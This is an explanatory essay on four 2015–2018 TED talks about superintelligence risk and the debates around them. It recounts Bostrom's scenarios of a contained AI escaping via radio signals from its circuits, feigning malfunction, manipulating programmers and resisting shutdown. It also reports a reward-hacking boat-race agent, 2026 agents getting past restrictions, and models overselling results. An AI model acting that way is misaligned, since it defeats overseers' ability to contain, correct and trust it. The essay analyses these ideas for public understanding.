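# The TED talks on superintelligence risk by Bostrom, Harris, Russell and Tegmark, 2015 to 2018

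## What were the four talks, and what ideas do they assume?

Between 2015 and 2018, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark each gave a TED talk about machines that become smarter than people. All four expected such machines to arrive sooner or later, and all four thought people could lose control of them. The talks, which together last about 66 minutes, brought these ideas to a general audience. According to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, the ideas had grown up "at the margins of academic thought".

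### TED and its stage

TED, short for Technology, Entertainment, Design, is a nonprofit organisation that holds conferences and puts the talks online for free. Richard Saul Wurman and Harry Marks held the first conference in 1984. It lost money, and they waited six years to hold another. According to TED's own history, the conference then took place every year in Monterey, California. In 2001 the Sapling Foundation, a nonprofit set up by the magazine publisher Chris Anderson, bought TED, and Anderson became its curator. TED posted its first talks online on 27 June 2006. Ten years later it had posted more than 2,000, according to RNZ's *TED head Chris Anderson on the power of a good talk* (2016).

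TED limits its talks to 18 minutes. Anderson explained that this is "long enough to be serious and short enough to hold people's attention", according to Fortune's *Why TED talks are better than the last speech you sat through* (2014). He also thought it was the right length for a video that people would share. TED does not enforce the limit strictly, and its list of talks for spring 2015 includes one on poverty that lasts nearly 22 minutes. All four talks on superintelligence kept within the limit.

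A curatorial team selects the speakers for TED's main conferences, each of which has more than 50, according to TED's *Conferences*. None of the four talks comes from a TEDx event, which local organisers run independently. *TED 2018* (White, 2018), an article in an events-industry magazine, reported that 1,500 people attended TED2018. In late 2016, TED was asking $6,000 for a place at its next TEDGlobal conference. The online audience is far larger, with millions of plays for each of the four talks.

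TED did not necessarily endorse the talks it hosted. In May 2017 it released both Russell's talk and one titled *Don't fear intelligent machines. Work with them*, by Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer twenty years earlier. Anderson took the subject seriously. In the year of Bostrom's talk, he answered a question about thinking machines from Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas. In his answer, *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, Anderson (2015) called it "incredibly unlikely" that Homo sapiens would still be the dominant intelligence on Earth in a thousand years. But he expected people and machines to merge into one connected system, which he thought more plausible than a machine that destroys its makers. He later included Harris's talk in his list of the ten most notable of 2016, reproduced in Fleex's *Curators picks top 10 TED talks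 of 2016*.

| Speaker | Profession | Talk | Event | Recorded | Released | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* | TED2015, Vancouver | March 2015 | April 2015 | 16:18 |
| Sam Harris | Neuroscientist and author | *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* | TEDSummit 2016, Banff | June 2016 | September 2016 | 14:27 |
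| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist | *3 principles for creating safer AI* | TED2017, Vancouver | April 2017 | May 2017 | 17:35 |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist | *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* | TED2018, Vancouver | April 2018 | June 2018 | 17:15 |

TED often publishes a talk on its own site weeks before it reaches YouTube, and many people cite the YouTube date, so the release dates need some care. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015) went up on YouTube on 27 April 2015, and TED's own list also has it in April. Harris's talk appeared on TED's site in September 2016. TED's newsletter *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016) announced it on 1 October, but the YouTube version dates from 19 October, according to Glasp, a site that summarises videos. *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017) entered TED's podcast feed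 on 15 May 2017. *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* (Tegmark, 2018) reached the same feed on 13 June 2018 and YouTube on 5 July.

Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark spoke at TED's flagship conference, which TED's *Past Conferences* places in Vancouver in each of the years they spoke. Harris spoke at TEDSummit, a five-day gathering in the Canadian Rockies for TED's most engaged followers, past speakers and volunteer organisers.

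The four speakers had different backgrounds. Bostrom had studied physics and philosophy, written a doctoral thesis on whether probability theory can be used to predict how long humanity will last, and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. Harris has a doctorate in neuroscience but is best known for his books, the first of which attacked religion; he had never built an AI system. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, had spent his career in AI and co-wrote the textbook from which much of a generation learned the subject, so he is the hardest of the four to dismiss as an outsider. Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, had shifted part of his research to AI and was president of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies.

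### The words they use

The word "intelligence" implies less in this literature than in ordinary speech. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) defines it as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", as quoted in the reader's notes on sive.rs. The definition doesn't require consciousness, feelings or good sense about which goals are worth having. A chess program has some intelligence by this measure, though of a very narrow kind.

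All four talks also depend on the premise that intelligence brings power over the world. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, wrote that humanity owes its position on Earth to its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. Few people would deny this about species, but it is less clear that it holds for a single machine, because no single human brain ever built a power station. Anderson wrote in his Edge essay that a society can be smarter than a smart person. Someone who thinks that human power comes mostly from institutions, tools and accumulated knowledge may still fear clever machines, but will probably expect them to need more time and more help before they can do much harm.

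Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Some surveys of researchers call it "human-level machine intelligence". An AGI program could, for example, keep a firm's accounts, translate its contracts, and then learn a job nobody had trained it for, about as well as a capable new employee.

Superintelligence is machine intelligence that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Chess programs have beaten the world's best players since the 1990s, but they don't count as superintelligent because they can only play chess. A superintelligent system would outdo the best physicists at physics, the best negotiators at negotiation, and the best programmers at writing software.

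That last skill leads to the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, set out the reasoning in 1965. If a machine could surpass any person at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's profile on TED's site quoted Good's sentence as an idea from Bostrom's book, but left out the condition.

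Whether machine self-improvement accelerates depends on how quickly each new design gets harder. Suppose the first machine needs 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor then needs 6 months for the next design, and its successor needs 3. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24, so in theory an unlimited number of generations fits into two years, though in practice limited supplies of chips and electricity would stop the process long before that. But if each new design is also twice as hard as the one before, the doubled speed and doubled difficulty cancel out, and progress stays steady at 12 months per generation. Good's reasoning establishes that machines could take over the work of improving machines. It doesn't settle whether their ability would grow faster than the difficulty of the next step, and much of the later disagreement about speed is about that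 question.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want. An experiment from the period of the talks shows why this is hard. In 2016 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The program scored about 20 percent more than human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it set its boat on fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race. In his talk, Bostrom called alignment "value-loading". A notice by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes his requirement that a machine's values match ours in new situations as well as in familiar ones where people can easily check.

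The control problem is how to keep a system smarter than people from acting against their interests. Imagine a company that asks such a system to write the software for a national power grid. The software passes every test, but it is too complicated for any engineer to follow, and somebody has to decide whether to switch it on. One answer to the control problem is alignment, since a system that has the same goals as people doesn't need to be restrained. Another is to limit what the system can access or do, but those limits have to hold even though the system is better at finding loopholes than the people who set them. Russell later put the problem of control in the subtitle of a book, and he was still explaining it to general audiences in Russell and Woodson (2020), an interview for the Carnegie Council.

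An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The impact of an asteroid as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs would be an example. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people or more, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because the population recovered. The definition also includes futures in which people survive but never regain what they lost, for instance under a world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. People who think in these terms give so much attention to events they may consider improbable because a disaster with no recovery affects all later generations as well.

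### The mood of the time, and the machines

The talks came during a public argument about the dangers of AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a dense work of analytic philosophy, was published in 2014 and unexpectedly became a best-seller. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, writing: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates also recommended the book, and Khatchadourian quotes him as saying of those who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. Khatchadourian noticed that most of the people who dismissed the danger were, and that many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction.

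By 2015 superintelligence risk had become a respectable topic for panels. In September of that year the World Economic Forum held an hour-long session in Dalian, China, titled *What If: Machines Outsmart Us All?* (2015). In *A Difficult Topic*, his reply to Edge, Bostrom (2015) complained that people discussing the subject were "too quick to form an opinion" and kept bringing up science fiction. Companies also responded. On 28 September 2016, in the week TED released Harris's talk, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft jointly launched a Partnership on AI to develop good practice. A commentary from York University in Toronto asked whether this was the answer Harris had hoped for.

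AI's abilities in those years were impressive in places but very uneven. In February 2015, a month before Bostrom spoke, the London company DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. It reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must carry out a long series of moves before earning any points, it scored zero. Robots were further behind. At the end of that year, Khatchadourian wrote that AI systems "can barely guide robots to open doors".

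The next step was Go, which has far too many possible positions for a computer to search by brute force. Many experts had expected computers to need another decade to beat the best players. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Harris gave his talk three months later, and Russell opened his the following year with a picture of Lee. In December 2017, four months before Tegmark's talk, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and learned the rest by playing against itself. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played better chess than Stockfish, then the leading chess program.

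Each of these programs worked in a closed world with fixed rules and a clear score, and DeepMind had to train a new network for every game. The programs were evidence that machines could learn and could far surpass the best humans, but they were much weaker evidence about AGI. Large language models, which would later make general ability look close, hardly existed yet. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind these models, in June 2017, two months after Russell's talk. OpenAI released its first GPT model on 11 June 2018, two days before Tegmark's talk appeared in TED's podcast feed.

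## What did Nick Bostrom argue in 2015?

Bostrom compressed the main argument of his book *Superintelligence* into sixteen minutes, with some jokes and a few deliberately cartoonish examples. Stripped of those, Bostrom's reasoning has eight steps:

1. Small differences between brains can make an enormous difference to what a species achieves.
2. Computers can in principle process information much faster than brains, and they can be much bigger.
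3. AI will therefore probably pass human level at some point and keep going.
4. A superintelligence might be powerful enough to get whatever it wants.
5. High intelligence doesn't give a system any particular goal, so it may want something that people would find worthless or terrible.
6. People can't count on switching such a system off or keeping it locked up.
7. The lasting protection is a system that learns what people value and wants the same things.
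8. Building such a system is harder than building just any superintelligence, so people should solve as much of the problem as they can beforehand.

Bostrom wasn't equally confident in every step of this argument. He cited a survey in which the experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050, but added that "nobody really knows". He said a superintelligence would get what it wants "at least in some scenarios". He concluded only that preparing for the problem is well worth doing. Whether a listener agrees depends on how likely she thinks it is that all the steps are true. If she gives each of the first six steps an 80 percent chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent, which is high enough to justify preparing for a danger of this size. If she gives each step 30 percent, the chance falls below one in a thousand.

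### From Kanzi to Ed Witten

Bostrom began with pictures of Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned 200 symbols, and Ed Witten, a physicist famous for his work on string theory. Their brains are basically the same organ, Bostrom said, though Witten's is larger and perhaps wired a little differently. He argued that the differences can't be very complicated, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve and only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor. These minor changes led "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles", and Bostrom inferred that another change in the physical basis of thinking could have consequences just as large.

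Witten had teachers, libraries and several centuries of physics to build on, but culture can't explain the whole gap, because Kanzi grew up at a research centre among people who worked hard to teach him and didn't learn physics. A better objection is that a small change can still be very hard to find. Evolution took millions of years and a huge number of animals to produce this one, and the comparison doesn't help engineers work out where to look for the next.

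Bostrom argued that the physical limits on computation are far higher for machines than for brains. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor running at one gigahertz switches a billion times, or five million times as often. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres per second at most, and in computers they can approach the speed of light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. These figures support his claim about limits well, but they don't show that a machine would think five million times faster than a person. The brain makes up for slow neurons by running tens of billions of them at once, and a large AI model needs a vast number of transistor operations to produce a single word. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom also argued that each copy of a machine mind has the advantage of starting with everything its predecessors knew,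 while every human child starts from nothing, but he left this point out of the talk.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Bostrom also argued that AI would quickly pass human level once it got there. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," he said. He drew a scale of intelligence that starts at zero and runs through the mouse and the chimpanzee, with the village idiot and the physicist Edward Witten almost together further along. Most people, he said, instead imagine the village idiot at one end of the scale and Einstein or Witten far away at the other. On Bostrom's account, AI would need many years of hard work to reach the mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, but would be past Witten "a few moments later".

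In his TED talk the following year, Sam Harris drew a similar line from a chicken to "you and me" and then to John von Neumann, a mathematician whose quickness astonished other great mathematicians. Harris used it to argue that there is a lot of room above von Neumann, while Bostrom's main point was that the range of human intelligence is narrow. One could be true without the other. If the human range is narrow but the scale ends just above it, machines would overtake everyone quickly and then level off.

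The best-known attack on the idea of a scale of intelligence is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired. Kelly named Bostrom's graph as an example of the mistake. He wrote that nobody can rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence is many abilities. He added that engineers always face trade-offs, so no general-purpose mind will beat specialised ones at their own jobs. He also asked why the limit of intelligence should be far above human level rather than roughly at it. TED's ideas site also gave this view space in May 2017, when it published *Why we need to create AI that thinks in ways that we can't even imagine* (Kelly,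 2017).

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting for accuracy and hitting for power. These are separate skills, but every major-league center fielder is better than the blog's author at all of them, so "better" has a clear meaning. The idea of superintelligence therefore still makes sense, because its definition requires a machine to beat the best humans at nearly every intellectual task and doesn't require a single score. But if there are many abilities, machines will pass people in one after another, perhaps decades apart, and not at a single moment like Bostrom's train going through the station.

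The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, have since made Kelly's objection more precise. They accept that intelligence can be more or less general, but argue that any single score depends on arbitrary weights. Suppose an AI system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, and a person scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the system scores higher overall, by 60 to 55. If planning counts double, the person scores higher, by 57 to 50. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, and they warn against reading too much into either. They also quote a passage from Bostrom's book in which he notes that bats beat people at sonar and calculators beat them at arithmetic. He knew that a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another, and he used the single line to simplify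 his talk, though his claim about speed depended on it.

How quickly has AI actually crossed the human range? The answer varies enormously from one field to another.

| Field | Near an ordinary person | Beyond the best people | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967: a program beats a club player in a tournament | 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | 30 years |
| Go | 1968: a program beats complete beginners | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 48 years |
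| Mathematics | 2021: a model scores 55 percent on school word problems, against 60 percent for children aged 9 to 12 | 2026: AI helps to settle famous open problems | 5 years |

Mathematics fits Bostrom's picture much better than chess and Go, where machines spent decades within the range of human players. AI research took 65 years to produce a program that could do word problems about as well as a ten-year-old. Five years later, in November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

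The contrast probably reflects how research works as much as how levels of intelligence are spaced. Researchers took decades to find a good method for Go. But in 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's program that used no human games, took three days to go from playing random moves to playing far better than any human. Once people have a method that keeps improving with more computing power, it may pass quickly through the range of human ability.

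Kelly was still right that one line can't describe these systems. In the autumn of 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the models could not yet do the staff's jobs. It is hard to place a technology on Bostrom's scale when it can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't replace a research group's staff. Kelly was less accurate in predicting that no AI would be general-purpose, since single models now write software, translate and do advanced mathematics.

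### Would there be an explosion?

The short human stretch doesn't by itself imply an intelligence explosion, which would also require AI to take over AI research and speed it up. Until 2026 people did nearly all the research that carried AI from school arithmetic to open problems. Bostrom said little in his talk about how AI would take over this work and accelerate it. In the 2009 essay, he described a scenario in which self-improvement leads to radical superintelligence within "weeks, hours", though he also allowed for a more gradual transition with several competing systems.

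In November 2017 François Chollet, a Google researcher who created the widely used machine-learning software Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. On his website Chollet traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to "a profound misunderstanding" of both intelligence and self-improving systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Three of their disagreements matter most for Bostrom's argument.

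Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He took it to mean that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, an 18th-century rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67 percent. The rule can learn any bias, so it is more general than one that always gives 73 percent. A person is more general still, because she also notices when heads and tails alternate. Such learning would be useless if every sequence were equally likely, as the theorem assumes. The real world has patterns, so Yudkowsky clearly has the stronger argument here.

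Chollet also argued that if intelligence alone determined power, the people with the highest IQs would have taken over the world, and they haven't. Yudkowsky replied, like Bostrom, that humans span only a short stretch of the range of possible intelligence. All human brains are about the same size and speed, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that nobody would reach the Moon.

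More recently, Chollet has called intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound, according to Towell's blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, which quotes him and mostly disagrees. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and eventually there is little left to improve. But a limit on how efficiently a mind learns does not limit how much it can learn. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day for sixty years would need more than twenty lifetimes to play that many. The program learned far less from each game than a human does and still became much stronger.

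Chollet's best argument in his 2017 essay is that when one part of a system improves, the other parts hold it back. Civilisation has been improving its own tools for centuries, he wrote, yet science advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has soared. Yudkowsky, a leading believer in an intelligence explosion, pointed out that world economic output has grown exponentially despite such bottlenecks. That disproves the claim that such systems can't grow exponentially, but exponential growth can be slow. At 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science and blamed bureaucracy. He also expected bottlenecks to limit most of the gain from greater speed. He guessed that processors a thousand times faster would speed up AI research fivefold at most, and that researchers thinking a thousand times faster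 might speed it up fiftyfold.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains who has influence, but thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because science keeps producing better research tools.

Kelly also made a bottleneck argument. He used the name "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can cure cancer just by reading everything written about it, because someone still has to run experiments, and cells take time to grow. There is now some evidence for this. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The objection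 is weaker for AI research, where the experiments run on computers. These still take time and chips, but they don't depend on how fast cells grow.

Kelly also complained in 2017 that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, and that nobody could show him an output that doubled at regular intervals. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now has such a measure. It estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own, based on the time a person would need. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven, and reports that Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. About two years later, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 240-fold increase. This doesn't mean that the newer model is 240 times as intelligent,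 and rising budgets and AI's own contribution could explain the increase.

An intelligence explosion depends on how much AI progress comes from AI itself, and the evidence on this conflicts. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with around 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when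 other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His remark may reflect newer developments, but he made it in an interview, while the October report was supported by figures.

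Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent by giving two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to devise a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by reworking older ideas. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training still couldn't match its result. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, though they also called recent progress exceptionally fast.

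These findings can be reconciled. An AI system that can't invent a good training method can still write code and run experiments for the people who do. But the work people still do themselves limits how much AI can speed up a project. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Chollet would have predicted this. The feedback that Good and Bostrom described has probably begun, but a doubling of pace over a year is far slower than "weeks, hours". It remains to be seen whether AI can remove the other bottlenecks too, though METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the coming year.

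### Goals and confinement

Bostrom's argument about goals doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He asked the audience to think of intelligence as an "optimization process", something that steers the future towards a particular outcome. On this definition, how skilled a system is implies nothing about which outcome it pursues. In his book he called this the orthogonality thesis. As a claim about what is possible, it is hard to deny if intelligence means skill at reaching goals. But it doesn't predict which goals real systems will have, and engineers don't choose those goals at random.

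Bostrom linked odd goals to danger through the idea of an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with almost any final goal. He imagined a superintelligence given the task of solving a hard mathematical problem. It turns the planet into a giant computer to think better, and it treats people as a threat because they might interfere. His examples of machines that make people smile and of King Midas also warn about badly chosen goals. In an interview the year before, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), he made a stronger claim, that most final goals would lead to humanity's destruction if an agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. That condition is important because the AI systems that have since solved hard mathematical problems without taking over the planet had no means of taking it over.

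Bostrom argued that switching the machine off could be hard because people may have come to depend on it, as they depend on the internet, which has no off switch. He also argued that an intelligent opponent would expect the attempt and plan around it.

He then considered confining the system. Engineers could run it inside secure software, but human hackers find bugs in such software all the time. They could disconnect it from every network, but hackers get around that too, by talking employees into giving away their passwords. Bostrom added that the system might vary the currents in its own circuits to send radio signals. It might also pretend to malfunction and manipulate the programmers who inspect it, or offer them the design for a useful device with a hidden side effect. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel had demonstrated something like the radio idea in 2014, when they used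 the signals from a computer's display cable to send data from an isolated machine to a nearby phone.

Bostrom concluded that people "should not be confident" they could contain a superintelligence forever, and the examples support this. His stronger conclusion, "Sooner or later, it will out", needs an extra assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the chance of escape stays at 2 percent a year, the probability of an escape within 50 years is about 64 percent. If safeguards improve faster than the system, the total probability may stay small. Bostrom would say that a superintelligence improves faster than its safeguards. In 2026, AI agents far short of superintelligence repeatedly got past restrictions that their developers or testers had placed on them. Confinement can still delay the escape of weaker systems, which Bostrom didn't deny.

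### Learning what people value

Bostrom expected any box to fail eventually, so he wanted a system that would still be safe after it escaped because it "shares our values". He thought it hopeless to write those values down in a programming language, which would require defining "fair", and everything else that matters, precisely enough for a computer. He proposed instead that the system use its intelligence to learn what people value. Its builders would design its motivation so that it pursued those values, or did what it predicted people would approve of. He was "fairly optimistic" that this could work.

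The approach is attractive because it improves as the machine gets smarter and understands people better. Nearly all the difficulty, though, lies in making the system care about the values it has learned. A skilled con artist understands his victims' values very well without caring about them. Bostrom covered this problem in half a sentence about how the system's motivation would be constructed. He also spoke of "our values" as if people agreed about them.

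His two versions can also lead to different behavior. A system that pursues what people value would tell a patient the truth about a failed treatment, while one that pursues approval might say whatever pleases the patient. AI companies later adopted something close to the approval version when they began training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards whatever looks good to the rater. The models in Epoch AI's experiment wrote reports that oversold their results, which can win approval from a reader who doesn't check them.

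Bostrom argued that work on safety should start early. Making a superintelligence is very hard, and making a safe one takes additional work, so the danger is that somebody will build one before anyone has worked out how to make it safe. He conceded that some parts of the solution might have to wait until researchers knew how the machine would be built. This turned out to be a large concession, because in 2015 the transformer was still two years away, and researchers could hardly have worked out in advance how to train today's language models safely.

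## What did Sam Harris argue in 2016?

Bostrom spent much of his talk on how a superintelligence might behave and how to make it safe. Harris focused more on why people should expect one and why they weren't frightened. He told his TED audience that AI could ultimately destroy humanity and that he found it hard to see how it wouldn't, and he predicted that most of them would think this was "kind of cool".

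### Two doors

Harris asked the audience to imagine two doors. Behind the first, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines. He said intelligence and automation are so valuable that only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid could stop that progress. It would have to stop it permanently, "generation after generation", which would make it almost by definition the worst thing that ever happened. Behind the second door, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than humans. The machines then begin to improve themselves, and the result may be the intelligence explosion that Good described.

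But technologies do stall without a catastrophe. Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976 and retired in 2003, and no airline has replaced it. Harris could answer that a pause of a few decades only delays the second door, and that AI is worth far more than supersonic travel. That is fair, but if only a permanent halt counts as stopping, superintelligence could still be a thousand years away, which makes the choice between the doors much less informative.

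People might also stop developing AI on purpose, which Harris didn't consider in the talk. Harris (2025) said in *More From Sam*, an episode of his podcast Making Sense, that he didn't think a halt was "in the cards under any regime".

### Three assumptions

Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, Harris said, must find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
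2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans don't stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Harris thought the claim about information processing was more than an assumption, because brains are made of atoms and have achieved general intelligence. This shows that some physical system can be generally intelligent, but not quite that a computer can, since living cells might contribute something that chips can't. Although a simulated storm makes nobody wet, a simulated calculator really does add. If intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, it looks much more like adding, because a correct proof is just as good when it comes from a computer.

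The linguist Emily Bender objects to the comparison between brains and computers. In a February 2026 lecture, which Voices of VR summarised, she said that neuroscientists use it as a metaphor and still debate it, while AI marketing uses it in a way that dehumanises people. She may well be right about the marketing. But Harris's argument only requires machines that can accomplish what people accomplish, whether or not they work the way brains do. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, before anyone had settled how brains work.

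Harris assumed that people will keep improving their machines, and said that the rate of progress doesn't matter because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". This is a mistake, because machines could keep improving forever without reaching human level if the gains kept shrinking. Suppose a machine scores 50 on a scale where people score 100. It gains 20 points in the next decade, 10 in the one after that, then 5, and so on, with the gain halving each decade. Its score would keep rising but never reach 90.

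Harris's partial answer is that human brains prove that physics sets no limit below the human level. But a particular method can have a lower limit, and engineers could then take any length of time to find a different one. The computer scientist Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, flatly denies that Anthropic and OpenAI are able to build superintelligent AI. By contrast, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, pointed to a rising index that combines more than 40 tests of AI ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the matter, but the scores are public and show no levelling off so far. AI has already reached the human level in mathematics. Progress could still level off below it in the everyday work of a research group, which the models that Epoch AI tested in the autumn of 2026 couldn't yet take over.

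Harris (2026) repeated this part of the argument almost unchanged in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a podcast episode with the technology critic Tristan Harris (no relation).

Harris called the assumption that humans are not near the peak of intelligence "the crucial insight", and it is the easiest of the three to believe. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and evolution didn't select it for doing physics. In chess and Go, programs passed the best human players and kept improving. But surpassing humans doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous. A chess program plays far better than any human and threatens nobody, because it has no goals outside the game. How far machines can surpass us matters if something else goes wrong, since people will find it harder to predict or check a machine that is far above them than one that is slightly above them.

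### The missing premise

If all three assumptions are true, and progress doesn't level off too early, people will eventually build a superintelligence, but it doesn't follow that it will harm them. Harris introduced the assumptions as reasons to think superintelligent AI is inevitable, and Davey (2016) presented them the same way in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute. To conclude that the result would be catastrophic, Harris also needed to assume that people will probably fail to give the machine goals close enough to their own, and won't be able to correct or stop it afterwards.

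Harris said machines might become so competent that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us", and compared the result to the way people treat ants. He said there would probably be only one chance to get the initial conditions right. But he gave no reason to expect a divergence. Few people had argued for one at length at the time. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, there was very little writing on existential accidents with AI apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays.

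Harris didn't claim that greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, a premise that skeptics often attack. In the talk he said that machines becoming "spontaneously malevolent" was not the worry. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode with the psychologist Steven Pinker, asked whether the premise is true.

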